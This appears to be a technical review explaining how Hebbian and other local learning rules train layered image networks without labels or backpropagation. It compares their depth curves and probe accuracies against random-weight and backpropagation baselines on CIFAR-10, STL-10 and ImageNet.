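# Learning layered visual features without labels or backpropagation: how local learning rules work and how far they scale

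## What the question asks and how answers are measured

In a well-trained deep neural network that classifies images, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later layers respond to textures, parts and whole objects, and the last layer turns the result into a label. Engineers nearly always train all the layers together with backpropagation, an algorithm that measures the error at the output and passes corrections back through every layer. A smaller group of researchers studies how much a network can learn without labels or an error signal from the layers above. In such a network, each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends, or each layer changes according to its own objective. It is still unclear whether features learned this way become more useful as layers are added, or whether the second and third layers add nothing to the first.

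### Layered networks and backpropagation

Layer $l$ of such a network takes the activities $h_{l-1}$ of the layer below, multiplies them by a matrix of weights $W_l$, adds a bias $b_l$, and passes each result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$a_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \sigma(a_l)$$

The image is $h_0$. Each row of $W_l$ describes the input pattern that excites one unit, and this is what it means for the unit to "detect" a feature.

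Networks for images restrict the weights $W_l$. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input only from a small patch, and the same set of weights applies at every position. Each learned feature (a "channel") therefore produces a map of where it occurs in the image. Pooling then shrinks the map by averaging neighbouring responses or keeping the largest. Repeating convolution and pooling lets units in higher layers draw on more of the image. *Hebbian Learning with Gradients* (Miconi, 2021) uses a three-layer network whose units cover squares 5, 10 and 20 pixels wide, from the bottom layer to the top.

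Training starts from a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to find each weight's effect on that number. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, set out the recursion. Writing $\delta_l$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $h_l$, $\eta$ for a small step size and $\odot$ for multiplication element by element, it comes to this:

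$$\delta_l = W_{l+1}^{T}\big(\sigma'(a_{l+1}) \odot \delta_{l+1}\big), \qquad \Delta W_l = -\eta\,\big(\sigma'(a_l) \odot \delta_l\big)\,h_{l-1}^{T}$$

The formula for $\Delta W_l$ changes each weight by the product of the error $\delta_l$ at the upper unit and the activity of the lower one. This update is local except for the computation of $\delta_l$.

### Why backpropagation is not local

Computing $\delta_l$ requires $W_{l+1}^{T}$: the weights through which layer $l$ drives the layer above, run in reverse. Biological synapses carry signals one way, so a brain would need a second set of return connections whose strengths exactly mirror the first. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. It has turned out to be the softest of the objections. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced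 the mirrored weights with random ones and found that useful teaching signals still got through. (On ImageNet, though, Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and its relatives did much worse than backpropagation.)

With random return weights, the error must still get from the output to every earlier layer, however distant. It also travels as a separate kind of signal, which *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists as the "global feedback pathway problem": the signal changes weights but does not directly affect neural activity, whereas feedback in the cortex does.

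Backpropagation also constrains when a layer can update its weights. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues gave the standard definitions in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016). Under update locking, a layer cannot change its weights until all the layers that depend on it have finished their forward pass. Under backwards locking, it must also wait for them to finish their backward pass. Later authors mostly use "update locking" for the whole delay. The system has to store every layer's activity during this delay because the formula for $\Delta W_l$ needs $h_{l-1}$ when the error arrives.

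Weight transport and update locking increase the memory and power a chip needs. Frenkel, Lefebvre and Bol (2021) point out in *Learning Without Feedback* that weight transport constrains the order in which a chip can read its memory, and that update locking forces it to buffer the inputs and activations of all its layers. They had built a processor that learns on the chip with a rule that avoids both problems, and the learning circuitry added 16.8% to its power use and 11.8% to its silicon area. Avoiding weight transport matters even more in neuromorphic hardware, which stores each weight inside the device that computes with it. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* that having to transpose the stored weights defeats much of the purpose of that design.

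Neuroscientists want to know what the brain does instead of backpropagation. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* notes that the representations in trained deep networks resemble those in the neocortex, which suggests that something like deep learning happens there. Some researchers look for circuitry that could deliver backpropagation's error. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* models cortical circuits in which a local update recovers exactly the error term above. The other possibility is that cortex builds its hierarchy without such an error, which would be much easier to believe if a simulation showed it working. Bartunov and colleagues argue that a proposed rule should match the brain's performance as well as its physiology, since a rule too weak to learn hard tasks cannot explain how an animal learns them. This is why papers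 about synapses include image benchmarks from machine learning.

### A ladder of locality

Researchers use "local" for learning rules that differ greatly in what they allow. It helps to sort these rules by what may influence a weight and how far an error signal travels.

| Rung | What may influence a weight | How far an error travels |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | The activity of the two units it connects, the weight itself, competition within the layer | Nowhere |
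| Layer-local | A loss defined on its own layer, sometimes with a broadcast signal or a second view of the input | Within one layer |
| Block-local | A loss at the top of a group of layers | Through that group |
| End-to-end | One loss at the output | Through the whole network |

The simplest strictly local rule is the plain Hebbian rule, $\Delta w \propto xy$, where $x$ is the lower unit's activity and $y$ is the upper unit's activity. Competition within the layer counts as local because cortical neurons inhibit their neighbours directly.

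The next level of locality gives each layer its own loss, and here the terminology becomes misleading. Wu, Delrocq and colleagues (2026), in *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?*, call such methods "completely local" and reserve "partially-local" for methods that work in blocks. But a typical layer-local rule compares a layer's responses to two pieces of an image, or to two different images, and needs a signal broadcast to the whole layer to mark which case applies. A plain Hebbian synapse uses neither the comparison nor the signal. Some layer-local methods also attach a small classifier to every layer, and Frenkel and colleagues observe that weight transport and update locking then recur on a smaller scale inside the layer.

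Block-local training is even less local, because it uses backpropagation within each block. Greedy InfoMax, a 2019 method, trains a network as separate modules. Journé and colleagues left one of its results out of their main comparison because each module had at least 15 layers and learned by ordinary backpropagation. Methods called "local" therefore range from those that use no backpropagation to those that use it through 15 or more layers.

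The ladder ranks rules by the information they use, not by their biological plausibility. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023) lists signals that a real synapse might have available: activity on both sides of the synapse, electrical spikes that travel back from the cell body, input to the neuron's apical dendrites, neuromodulators such as dopamine, and inhibition from nearby cells. By that list, a rule that uses a broadcast signal can be biologically plausible.

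Convolution is hard to classify as local because each weight serves every position in the image and its update sums contributions from all of them. A real synapse has no access to its counterparts elsewhere. Bartunov and colleagues say that such precise sharing has no empirical support. Journé and colleagues concede this but cite work in which separate weights come to match through biologically plausible rules. Most researchers treat convolution as part of the architecture and apply the word "local" only to the learning rule, and the ladder here does the same. "Strictly local" results from convolutional networks are therefore a little less strict than the term suggests.

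### Without labels, and without backpropagation

A method can learn without labels and still use backpropagation, or the other way round. SimCLR, a widely used form of self-supervised learning, trains a network to give matching features to two altered copies of the same image. It needs no labels, but it backpropagates one global loss through the whole network. Frenkel and colleagues' rule avoids backpropagation but needs labels. It gives each hidden layer a fixed random vector that depends only on the image's label, and the layer uses that vector to adjust its weights as soon as it has computed its output, without propagating any error. Only methods that use neither labels nor backpropagation bear directly on the question. The others are useful comparisons because they help show how much performance is lost by giving up labels and how much by giving up backpropagation.

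Local learning rules go back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Stacking layers came to prominence in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, and then Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, trained deep networks greedily, one layer at a time. They trained a layer on unlabelled data, froze it, and trained the next layer on its output. Deep networks were then very hard to train from random initial weights, and greedy training gave them a good starting point. In both papers, a further stage used labels to adjust all the layers together, so the 2006 results do not show how well the unsupervised layers would have worked alone. Better ways of setting the initial weights, and much more labelled data, later made pretraining unnecessary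 for most purposes, but greedy training is still the usual procedure for strictly local rules.

### Datasets and probes

Four image collections recur throughout this research.

| Dataset | Image size (pixels) | Classes | Training images | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 labelled | 10% |
| STL-10 | 96 × 96 | 10 | 5,000 labelled, 100,000 unlabelled | 10% |
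| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 labelled | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | Varies, often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | About 1.28 million labelled | 0.1% |

CIFAR-10 is the most common benchmark and the easiest to run. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists six animal classes and four vehicle classes, with 10,000 separate images for testing. Researchers studying unlabelled learning ignore the labels until the end.

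STL-10 suits the question better, because Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) introduced it for this kind of method in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. It has only 500 labelled training images per class but many unlabelled ones. Wu and colleagues say the unlabelled images come from the same ten classes, but Stanford University, which hosts the dataset, says they come from "a similar but different distribution". A learning rule therefore has to cope with some material that never appears in the test. Scores from different years are also hard to compare directly. Coates and colleagues reached 51.5% with a classifier trained on 100 labelled images per class, shrunk to 32 pixels, while Wu and colleagues used all 500 per class at full size.

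Researchers usually measure how good a set of features is by freezing the network and training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its outputs with labels. Even "label-free" work therefore uses labels at the end, but they cannot change the features. The classifier is linear because a more powerful one could separate the classes itself and make poor features look good. Miconi fits the classifier with a single regression, which is fast but slightly less accurate, while Journé and colleagues train theirs for 50 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet.

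A nearest-neighbour probe gives each test image the majority label among the training images whose features are closest to its own. It needs no training, which removes one source of variation, but the result depends on how one scales the features and measures distance. A linear probe, the norm in this field, can ignore a useless feature by giving it a weight of zero, whereas the distance calculation includes every feature. A layer with a few informative features among many irrelevant ones will therefore do worse on the nearest-neighbour test.

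### When a stack counts as a hierarchy

A depth curve plots probe accuracy against the layer the features are taken from. Here, a stack has learned a useful hierarchy if the curve rises with depth and, at each depth, the trained features give higher probe accuracy than features from the same network with its random starting weights.

A linear classifier trained on the outputs of random, untrained layers performs far better than chance. In the architecture that Journé and colleagues used, this random-weight baseline reaches 68.2% accuracy on STL-10, where chance is 10%, and 14.0% on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%. Part of the reason, according to Coates and colleagues, is that a large number of nonlinear projections of the data, however obtained, makes the classes easier to separate with a linear boundary. Pooling presumably helps too, by making the features less sensitive to small shifts.

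Quite a few learning rules do worse than leaving the weights random. When Journé and colleagues trained the same architecture with a standard Hebbian rule, in which only the most active unit learns, accuracy on STL-10 fell to 54.8%, well below the result with untrained weights. Their own rule, SoftHebb, which makes the competition between units softer, does beat that baseline. Rules that use labels can also fall below it. In the CIFAR-10 results that Journé and colleagues collected from earlier work, the label-driven rule of Frenkel and colleagues scores 65.6% when it trains the convolutional layers and 69.0% when those layers stay random.

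Both tests are needed because either can mislead alone, as Miconi's results on CIFAR-10 show. In the table, the plain network passes on activity only from the winning unit at each position. The modified network lets about half the units respond and removes 99% of the connections between layers.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, untrained | 43.3 | 21.1 | 10.6 |
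| Plain network, trained | 49.9 | 45.3 | 34.5 |
| Modified network, untrained | 52.4 | 57.2 | 56.3 |
| Modified network, trained | 58.6 | 64.2 | 64.6 |

The plain trained network passes the test of beating its untrained copy at every layer, by 24 points at the top, but each added layer makes its features worse. Its third layer scores below the untrained first layer and below the 37.3% that Coates and colleagues list for a classifier working on raw pixels. The untrained copy was easy to beat only because random weights under such harsh competition destroy nearly all the information, leaving its top layer at chance.

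The modified network's accuracy rises from layer 1 to layer 2 even without training, so a rising curve alone may reflect only the architecture. After training, this network passes both tests, but only modestly. Its lead over the baseline grows from about 6 points to about 8, although the step from layer 2 to layer 3 is too small to distinguish from noise.

### What distorts a probe

The number of features is the most familiar factor that distorts comparisons of accuracy. A wide shallow network can outscore a narrow deep one for reasons that have little to do with learning. Coates and colleagues tried several unsupervised algorithms on CIFAR-10, and nearly all of them improved as the number of features grew. The best was K-means, which sorts image patches into clusters and uses the cluster centres as features. Its accuracy was 77.9% with 1,600 features and 79.6% with 4,000. It had only a single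 layer, but at the time it beat every published result on the dataset, including those from deep networks.

The number of features a probe receives affects depth curves because layers rarely have the same size. In Miconi's network, the probe receives 400 numbers from layer 1 and 1,600 from layer 3, which favours layer 3. Journé and colleagues quadruple the number of channels at each layer while pooling cuts the number of positions to about a quarter, so the total number of features stays roughly constant. Comparing each layer with its own random-weight version partly corrects for differences in size, since both versions have the same number of features.

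Accuracy also depends on how a layer's responses are coded. When Coates and colleagues recorded only which of the 1,600 K-means clusters was nearest to each patch, they got 68.6%. The 77.9% came from the same learning algorithm with a graded code, in which every cluster closer than average gives a response. This nine-point difference is larger than many of the reported differences between learning rules.

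Some researchers read from several layers at once. Wu and colleagues, for example, join the features of multiple layers before they train the classifier. This is a sensible way to get the best accuracy from a network but a poor test of whether depth helped, because the early features can make up for information that the top layer has lost. The resulting score measures how useful the whole network is, and one still needs the depth curve to see which layers contribute.

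Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as crops, mirror images, colour shifts and blurred versions. In self-supervised learning, this adds human knowledge as well as data, because the researcher treats the copies as equivalent and so specifies which changes leave an object's identity intact. Wu and colleagues began with CLAPP, an earlier layer-local rule that compared separate patches of an image. Before changing its loss, they adopted SimCLR's augmentations and read from several layers. Their version scored 75.1% on STL-10, against 73.6% for the original, and none of this 1.5-point improvement came from a better way of assigning credit.

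## What one Hebbian layer learns and why plain stacking fails

The simplest network with a strictly local rule is a single linear unit. It has a weight vector $w$, responds to an input $x$ with $y = w^{T}x$, and then applies the plain Hebbian update:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, y\, x$$

A line of algebra shows what goes wrong. The squared length of the new weight vector is

$$|w + \eta y x|^2 = |w|^2 + 2\eta y^2 + \eta^2 y^2 |x|^2$$

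and neither of the added terms can be negative. Every input that gets a response makes the weights longer, longer weights give bigger responses, and bigger responses give bigger updates. Nothing in the rule ever shortens the weights, so they grow without bound.

Because $yx = xx^{T}w$, the average update over many inputs is $\eta C w$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^{T}$. If each input has a mean of zero, $C$ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the directions it stretches without turning. Each one's eigenvalue $\lambda$, the factor by which $C$ stretches it, equals the variance of the data in that direction. An averaged Hebbian step multiplies the part of $w$ along each eigenvector by $1 + \eta\lambda$. All the parts grow, but the part along the direction of greatest variance grows fastest and eventually becomes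 much larger than the rest, so $w$ turns toward that direction, which statisticians call the first principal component.

### Oja's rule

The plain rule therefore turns $w$ the right way while blowing up its length. In 1982 Erkki Oja repaired the length by adding a decay term:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, y\,(x - y\,w)$$

The new term, $-\eta y^2 w$, shrinks each weight in proportion to its own size and to the square of the unit's response. A synapse has access to both, so the rule is still strictly local. The average update becomes

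$$\eta\,\big(Cw - (w^{T}Cw)\,w\big)$$

Learning stops when $Cw = (w^{T}Cw)\,w$, so $w$ must be an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda = w^{T}Cw$. Since any eigenvector also satisfies $w^{T}Cw = \lambda|w|^2$, $w$ must have length one. Learning can stop at any eigenvector of length one, but only the one with the largest eigenvalue is stable. Near any of the others, a tiny component along a direction of greater variance grows until it dominates.

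Take two inputs that each have a variance of 3 and a covariance of 1:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 4, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 2. The weights start at $w = (1, 0)$, with $\eta = 0.1$. Then $Cw = (3, 1)$ and $w^{T}Cw = 3$, so the averaged update is $0.1 \times [(3,1) - 3\,(1,0)] = (0, 0.1)$ and the weights become $(1, 0.1)$. At the next step $Cw = (3.1, 1.3)$ and $w^{T}Cw = 3.23$, so the update is about $(-0.013, 0.098)$ and the weights become about $(0.987, 0.198)$.

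| Averaged steps | Plain Hebbian rule | Oja's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1.3, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (1.7, 0.26) | (0.987, 0.198) |
| 10 | (17.6, 11.4) | (0.785, 0.621) |
| 20 | (438, 399) | (0.716, 0.698) |
| Limit | Unbounded | (0.707, 0.707) |

In both columns, $w$ turns towards the diagonal. Under Oja's rule, the component of $w$ perpendicular to the diagonal shrinks by about a fifth at each step, and the length of $w$ settles at 1.

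A feature with high variance is not necessarily useful, though. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so the first principal component of an image patch is close to its average brightness, which helps little in telling a cat from a truck. Adding more units to the layer creates a second problem, because units that follow the same rule on the same inputs all end up with the same weights, apart from a possible sign flip.

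Terence Sanger's 1989 extension makes the units differ by putting them in order. Unit $i$ learns only from what the units before it, and the unit itself, have left unexplained:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, y_i\Big(x - \sum_{j \le i} y_j w_j\Big)$$

The units then learn the first, second and third principal components, and so on. However, the rule is not local, because the sum contains the weights of other units. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón, 2025) left the rule out of its model for this reason. In the same paper, a three-layer convolutional network with no competition, and so nothing to make its units differ, reached 19.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same network with hard competition reached 74.8%.

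### Hard competition is nearly K-means

Under hard winner-take-all, the unit with the largest response at a given image position gets $y = 1$ and every other unit gets $y = 0$. Miconi combined this with a Hebbian variant called the instar rule, which goes back to Stephen Grossberg:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, y\,(x - w)$$

The losers do not change at all. The winner moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the input.

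This is almost exactly the online form of K-means. Ordinary K-means assigns every data point to its nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The online form takes one point at a time and moves only the nearest centre. If a unit uses a learning rate of $1/n$ on its $n$th win, its weight vector is the mean of the inputs it has won.

The two procedures choose winners differently, since K-means takes the smallest distance and the Hebbian layer the largest response. But

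$$|x - w|^2 = |x|^2 - 2\,w^{T}x + |w|^2$$

so the choices agree whenever all the weight vectors have the same length. Miconi keeps every length at 1, and reports that the plain Hebbian rule, the instar rule and Oja's rule then give much the same results. Competition does most of the work. He also had to deal with "dead" units, which start so far from the data that they never win and so never learn. His network adds a bias to each unit and adjusts it until all the units win about equally often.

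Competition can find structure that principal components miss, including structure that remains in images after whitening. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes the correlations between pixels and gives every direction the same variance, so $C$ becomes the identity matrix. Oja's rule then has no principal direction to find, but k-means can still find clusters because they depend on more than pairwise correlations. On whitened CIFAR-10 images, Miconi's first layer learned striped edge detectors known as Gabor filters, along with units that contrast one colour with another and units that respond to flat patches of a single colour.

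The K-means experiments of Coates, Lee and Ng are therefore, give or take some details, also a measure of how far one layer of Hebbian competition can go: 79.6% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 features. One of the details turns out to matter a great deal for stacking. Coates and colleagues learned their cluster centres with hard assignments but did not pass hard assignments on to the classifier. If $z_k$ is the distance from a patch to centre $k$ and $\bar{z}$ is the average distance to all the centres, feature $k$ was

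$$f_k = \max(0,\ \bar{z} - z_k)$$

Researchers now call this the triangle code. It leaves roughly half of the features active, with graded values, and accounts for the nine-point advantage over outputting only the nearest centre. Hard competition does a lot of harm when used to output features but seems to do little when used to learn them.

### Pushing the runner-up away

Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, added an anti-Hebbian term to the competition. In its fast form, the algorithm ranks the units by how strongly an input drives them and updates unit $\mu$ by

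$$\Delta w_\mu = \eta\, g_\mu\,\big(x - (w_\mu^{T}x)\,w_\mu\big)$$

The factor $g_\mu$ is 1 for the top-ranked unit, $-\Delta$ for the unit at a chosen lower rank (usually the second), and 0 for the rest. Setting $g_\mu$ equal to the unit's own response would give Oja's rule. This formula keeps the Euclidean length of each weight vector near 1. The full version fixes a different measure of size, and in the experiments the fourth powers of each unit's weights summed to 1.

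The ranking is a shortcut for a slower, more biological process in which the units inhibit one another until only a few remain active. Units above a threshold then learn with a positive sign, and active units below it learn with a negative sign.

The anti-Hebbian term moves the runner-up's weights away from the input, so that two units do not learn the same pattern. It also produces negative weights, even though pixel values are never negative. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, these negative weights let a unit detect where ink is missing as well as where it is present.

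With 2,000 hidden units and a classifier trained with labels on top, the rule had an error rate of 1.52% on MNIST, compared with about 1.5% for the same network trained end to end with backpropagation. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where the rule reached 50.8% accuracy and backpropagation 55.3%. Neither CIFAR-10 figure is good, because every unit receives the whole image and would have to learn the same object separately for every place it might appear. Seven years earlier, k-means on small patches had scored more than 25 points higher than the rule.

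Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019), in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, therefore applied the rule to small square patches cut from the training images. They used the learned filters as the weights of a convolutional layer and compared the result with a network of the same size trained end to end.

| Accuracy (%) | Local filters | End-to-end backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one filter size | 72.2 | 72.9 |
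| CIFAR-10, five filter sizes | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 15.9 | 20.3 |

The Hebbian filters learned on the shrunken ImageNet reached 77.8% accuracy when transferred to CIFAR-10, compared with 77.7% for backpropagation filters transferred in the same way. Learning the ImageNet filters took 20 to 25 minutes, while end-to-end training took several hours. The local rule was faster partly because it needs only one layer in memory at a time.

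These results depend on using the filters in an unusual layer. Grinberg and colleagues scale every patch to unit length before applying a filter, then raise the positive responses to a high power, 40 in the simplest network. They say the same filters would give very poor accuracy in an ordinary convolutional layer. The backpropagation networks had only one convolutional layer and no dropout or data augmentation, and would have done better with either.

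So a first layer can do nearly as well without labels as with them, at least on CIFAR-10 and in a shallow network. Neither study trained a second layer. Krotov and Hopfield left stacking to a follow-up paper, and Grinberg and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm might be useful only in the first layer.

### A second principal-component layer learns nothing new

For linear layers, a short proof settles the matter. Suppose the first layer has $k$ units that have learned the first $k$ principal components, so that its output is $h = W_1 x$ and the rows of $W_1$ are the eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues. The covariance of the output is

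$$W_1 C\, W_1^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_1 & & 0 \\ & \ddots & \\ 0 & & \lambda_k \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries of this matrix are all zero, so no correlations remain for another layer to learn, and the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. A second layer with the same rule therefore learns $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ in its first unit, $(0, 1, \dots, 0)$ in its second, and so on. Each unit copies the one below it, so $W_2 W_1 = W_1$.

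In the worked example, a full first layer would produce two uncorrelated outputs with variances of 4 and 2. The top unit of the second layer would learn $(1, 0)$, which in terms of the original inputs is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the same direction the first layer's top unit had already learned. A second layer with fewer units than the first would drop the lowest-variance components, but a narrower first layer would have done that in one step.

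Rescaling the activities between layers, as most modern networks do, makes the problem slightly worse. If every output of the first layer has unit variance, the covariance is the identity matrix, and the second layer's learning rule favors no direction over another.

A simpler version of the argument covers linear layers trained by any rule. The product $W_2W_1$ is a single matrix, so a linear probe on the second layer is a linear function of the pixels. No stack of linear layers lets a linear probe separate classes that a linear classifier could not separate in the raw image.

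Neither argument holds if there is a nonlinear step between the layers. Setting negative responses to zero, for example, makes the outputs correlated again, so the next layer has something to learn. Every serious attempt at stacking includes a nonlinear step, and hard competition is itself strongly nonlinear.

### Why stacked competition learns bigger edges

A similar calculation shows what a second layer of hard competition learns. Suppose the first layer reports, at each position $p$ in a region of the image, only the winning channel $c(p)$. A second-layer unit that follows the K-means rule learns the average of these reports over all the regions it wins. To draw this feature in pixels, one replaces each report with the first-layer filter $f_c$ it stands for, at the right position, and adds everything up. If $w_{p,c}$ is the unit's weight from channel $c$ at position $p$, the picture is

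$$\sum_{p,c} w_{p,c}\, f_c(p) \;=\; \text{average of } \sum_p f_{c(p)}(p) \text{ over the regions won}$$

The right-hand side is an average of larger image patches, after one has redrawn each of them as a mosaic of first-layer filters. The second layer therefore carries out K-means again, on bigger patches and from a coarser copy of the image. (The calculation leaves out pooling and the rescaling of the weights. Pooling blurs the copy further.)

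K-means on bigger patches mostly finds bigger edges. Edges in photographs tend to continue in the same direction, so neighbouring winners are often edge detectors with the same orientation, and longer edges are among the most common large patterns. Corners, curves and parts of objects come in far more varieties. Presumably each variety is too rare to get its own cluster, so k-means averages it with other patterns into something simpler.

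Miconi found this when he inspected his plain network. The upper layers combined small edge detectors quite precisely into larger edge detectors and blobs, rather than merely copying individual channels from below. The top layer therefore holds roughly the same information as the first, with less precision about where things are. Journé and colleagues saw the same simple filters in the deeper layers of their hard-competition networks.

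The coding also loses information, and the layer sizes in Miconi's network limit how much each layer can carry. A CIFAR-10 image takes up about 24,600 bits. The first layer has 28 × 28 positions with one winner out of 100 channels at each, so its map can carry at most about 5,200 bits. The second layer has 12 × 12 positions and 196 channels, which allows at most about 1,100 bits, and the third has 4 × 4 positions and 400 channels, which allows about 140. In principle, 140 bits are more than enough to identify one of ten classes, but nothing in the learning rule favours the bits that distinguish the classes.

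Letting more units win did not solve this. When Miconi varied the number of winners from one to hundreds, accuracy changed little and the features became blurrier. One change that helped was to use different kinds of competition for learning and for output. In his modified network, only the winner learns, but each of the upper layers passes on its responses in the triangle code. Using the same kind of competition for both, whether hard or graded, gave worse results.

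The other change was to remove most connections between layers at random, which prevents a unit from assembling a complete large edge. With both changes, accuracy rose with depth instead of falling. The features that produce this gain are hard to interpret and do not look like the selective shape and object detectors that models of the visual cortex require. Miconi also tried two other ways of removing correlations between units, but neither improved performance.

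### Depth curves for hard competition

In their 2019 paper *Hebbian Learning Meets Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Giuseppe Amato and colleagues reported falling accuracy. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón later presented that paper's CIFAR-10 results and repeated part of the experiment.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Amato and colleagues | Repeat by Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón | Miconi, plain network |
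|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | – | – | 49.9 |
| 2 layers | 64 | – | 45.3 |
| 3 layers | 59.7 | 59.7 | 34.5 |
| 4 layers | 49 | 52.8 | – |

The columns come from different architectures, so only the trend within each is meaningful, and all three go down. Journé and colleagues group the 2021 experiments of Gabriele Lagani, one of Amato's co-authors, with these results because extra layers brought no significant improvement there either. Lagani and colleagues later used Sanger's rule to keep a five-layer network at about 60%. This avoids the collapse, but the result is about the same as with three layers of hard competition.

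The most serious challenge to this picture comes from Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón themselves, who showed that a stack of hard-competition layers does not have to end with accuracy in the thirties or fifties. They used hard competition in the widening architecture that Journé and colleagues had designed for SoftHebb. They also whitened the images and measured each unit's response by the angle between the input and the weights, so that the brightness of a patch did not matter. With three layers, accuracy was 74.8%, which is 15 points above their repeat of the older, narrower design. Inhibition between neighbouring positions, together with a rule whose threshold for strengthening a synapse adapts to recent activity, raised it to 76.0%.

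It is much less clear that depth produced the improvement. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón present their result as a record for hard competition and compare it with the 72.2% that Grinberg and colleagues got from the simpler of their two networks, each of which had a single trained layer. The three-layer stack did not beat the other network, which used five filter sizes and reached 76.6%, or single-layer K-means, which had reached 79.6%.

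None of the study's 15 configurations has untrained weights, so we can't tell how much of the 74.8% the wide architecture would have reached without training. The study also found no significant difference between Hebbian learning and backpropagation, which both averaged 75.2% over the last ten rounds of training. But Journé and colleagues got 84.0% from backpropagation with the same design, so the two methods probably matched here because the backpropagation run was weak.

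### Random weights as a rival

Journé and colleagues did run the missing control for their own version of hard competition, and the learned weights lost.

| Accuracy (%) | Random weights | Hard competition | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one convolutional layer | 63.9 | 62.7 | 72.4 |
| STL-10, full network | 68.2 | 54.8 | 74.5 |

Training lowers accuracy by about one point with a single layer and by more than 13 points in the full four-layer network on STL-10. The datasets differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, but the results are consistent with the idea that each layer of hard competition passes a poorer input to the next.

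Both of Miconi's trained networks beat their untrained copies at every layer, so his results do not really support Journé and colleagues' statement that their finding agrees with his. His results do show that architecture can matter more than learning, because at the top layer the modified network with random weights does far better than the plain network after training. Whether Hebbian learning beats random weights evidently depends on how the network codes its responses, and a single comparison does not settle the question for the whole family of rules.

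In 2019, Bernd Illing, Wulfram Gerstner and Johanni Brea tested how far biologically plausible learning could go with one hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that when the hidden layer was large, learning its weights without labels did no better than leaving them random. *SoftHebb* (2021), which introduced the rule of that name, cites their work as showing that an untrained random layer performs well in place of a trained competitive one. This makes it less impressive when a local rule matches backpropagation on MNIST.

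Random weights may work well because a large set of random filters covers all directions about equally, so two images that differ in the input usually still differ in the output. Hebbian filters cluster around common patterns in the data. This helps if those patterns distinguish the classes, but hurts if most of a layer's units learn slightly different versions of the same edge.

Softer competition does not by itself make stacking work either. Journé and colleagues first tried SoftHebb, in which all units learn to varying degrees, in fully connected networks. One hidden layer reached 43.9% on CIFAR-10, less than Krotov and Hopfield got from a layer of the same size. Adding a second layer reduced accuracy to 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.9% to 31.5% on STL-10. Backpropagation with one hidden layer reached 55.7% and 50.0% on the two datasets. To work in multiple layers, soft competition also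 needs convolution or something like it.

### Depth in a 2026 test

The more recent *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) tested a different kind of Hebbian rule in networks with one, five and ten hidden layers. The rule extends Oja's to many units that compete to explain the input, and it allows no negative weights. In the main experiments, the networks classified short video clips using features that two large pretrained networks had extracted from the pictures and sound, rather than pixels. After training, the researchers kept only about 10% of the connections in both the Hebbian networks and the backpropagation networks used for comparison.

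| Accuracy (%) | Hebbian, 1 layer | Hebbian, 5 layers | Backpropagation, 1 layer | Backpropagation, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVE (28 classes) | 58.5 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 53.3 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (30 classes) | 62.3 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| VGGSound100 (100 classes) | 60.6 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 57.9 |

Four extra Hebbian layers made no real difference on one dataset and lowered accuracy on the other two. With ten layers, accuracy on VGGSound100 dropped to between 7% and 10%.

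The learning rule is only partly to blame for this. Backpropagation also lost accuracy with depth on two of the three datasets, which suggests that the heavy pruning, or inputs that were already well processed, left little for extra layers to do. The ten-layer network's features also passed through a readout that deliberately limits information, and Inoue and colleagues say that a related rule had worked with ten layers without this limit.

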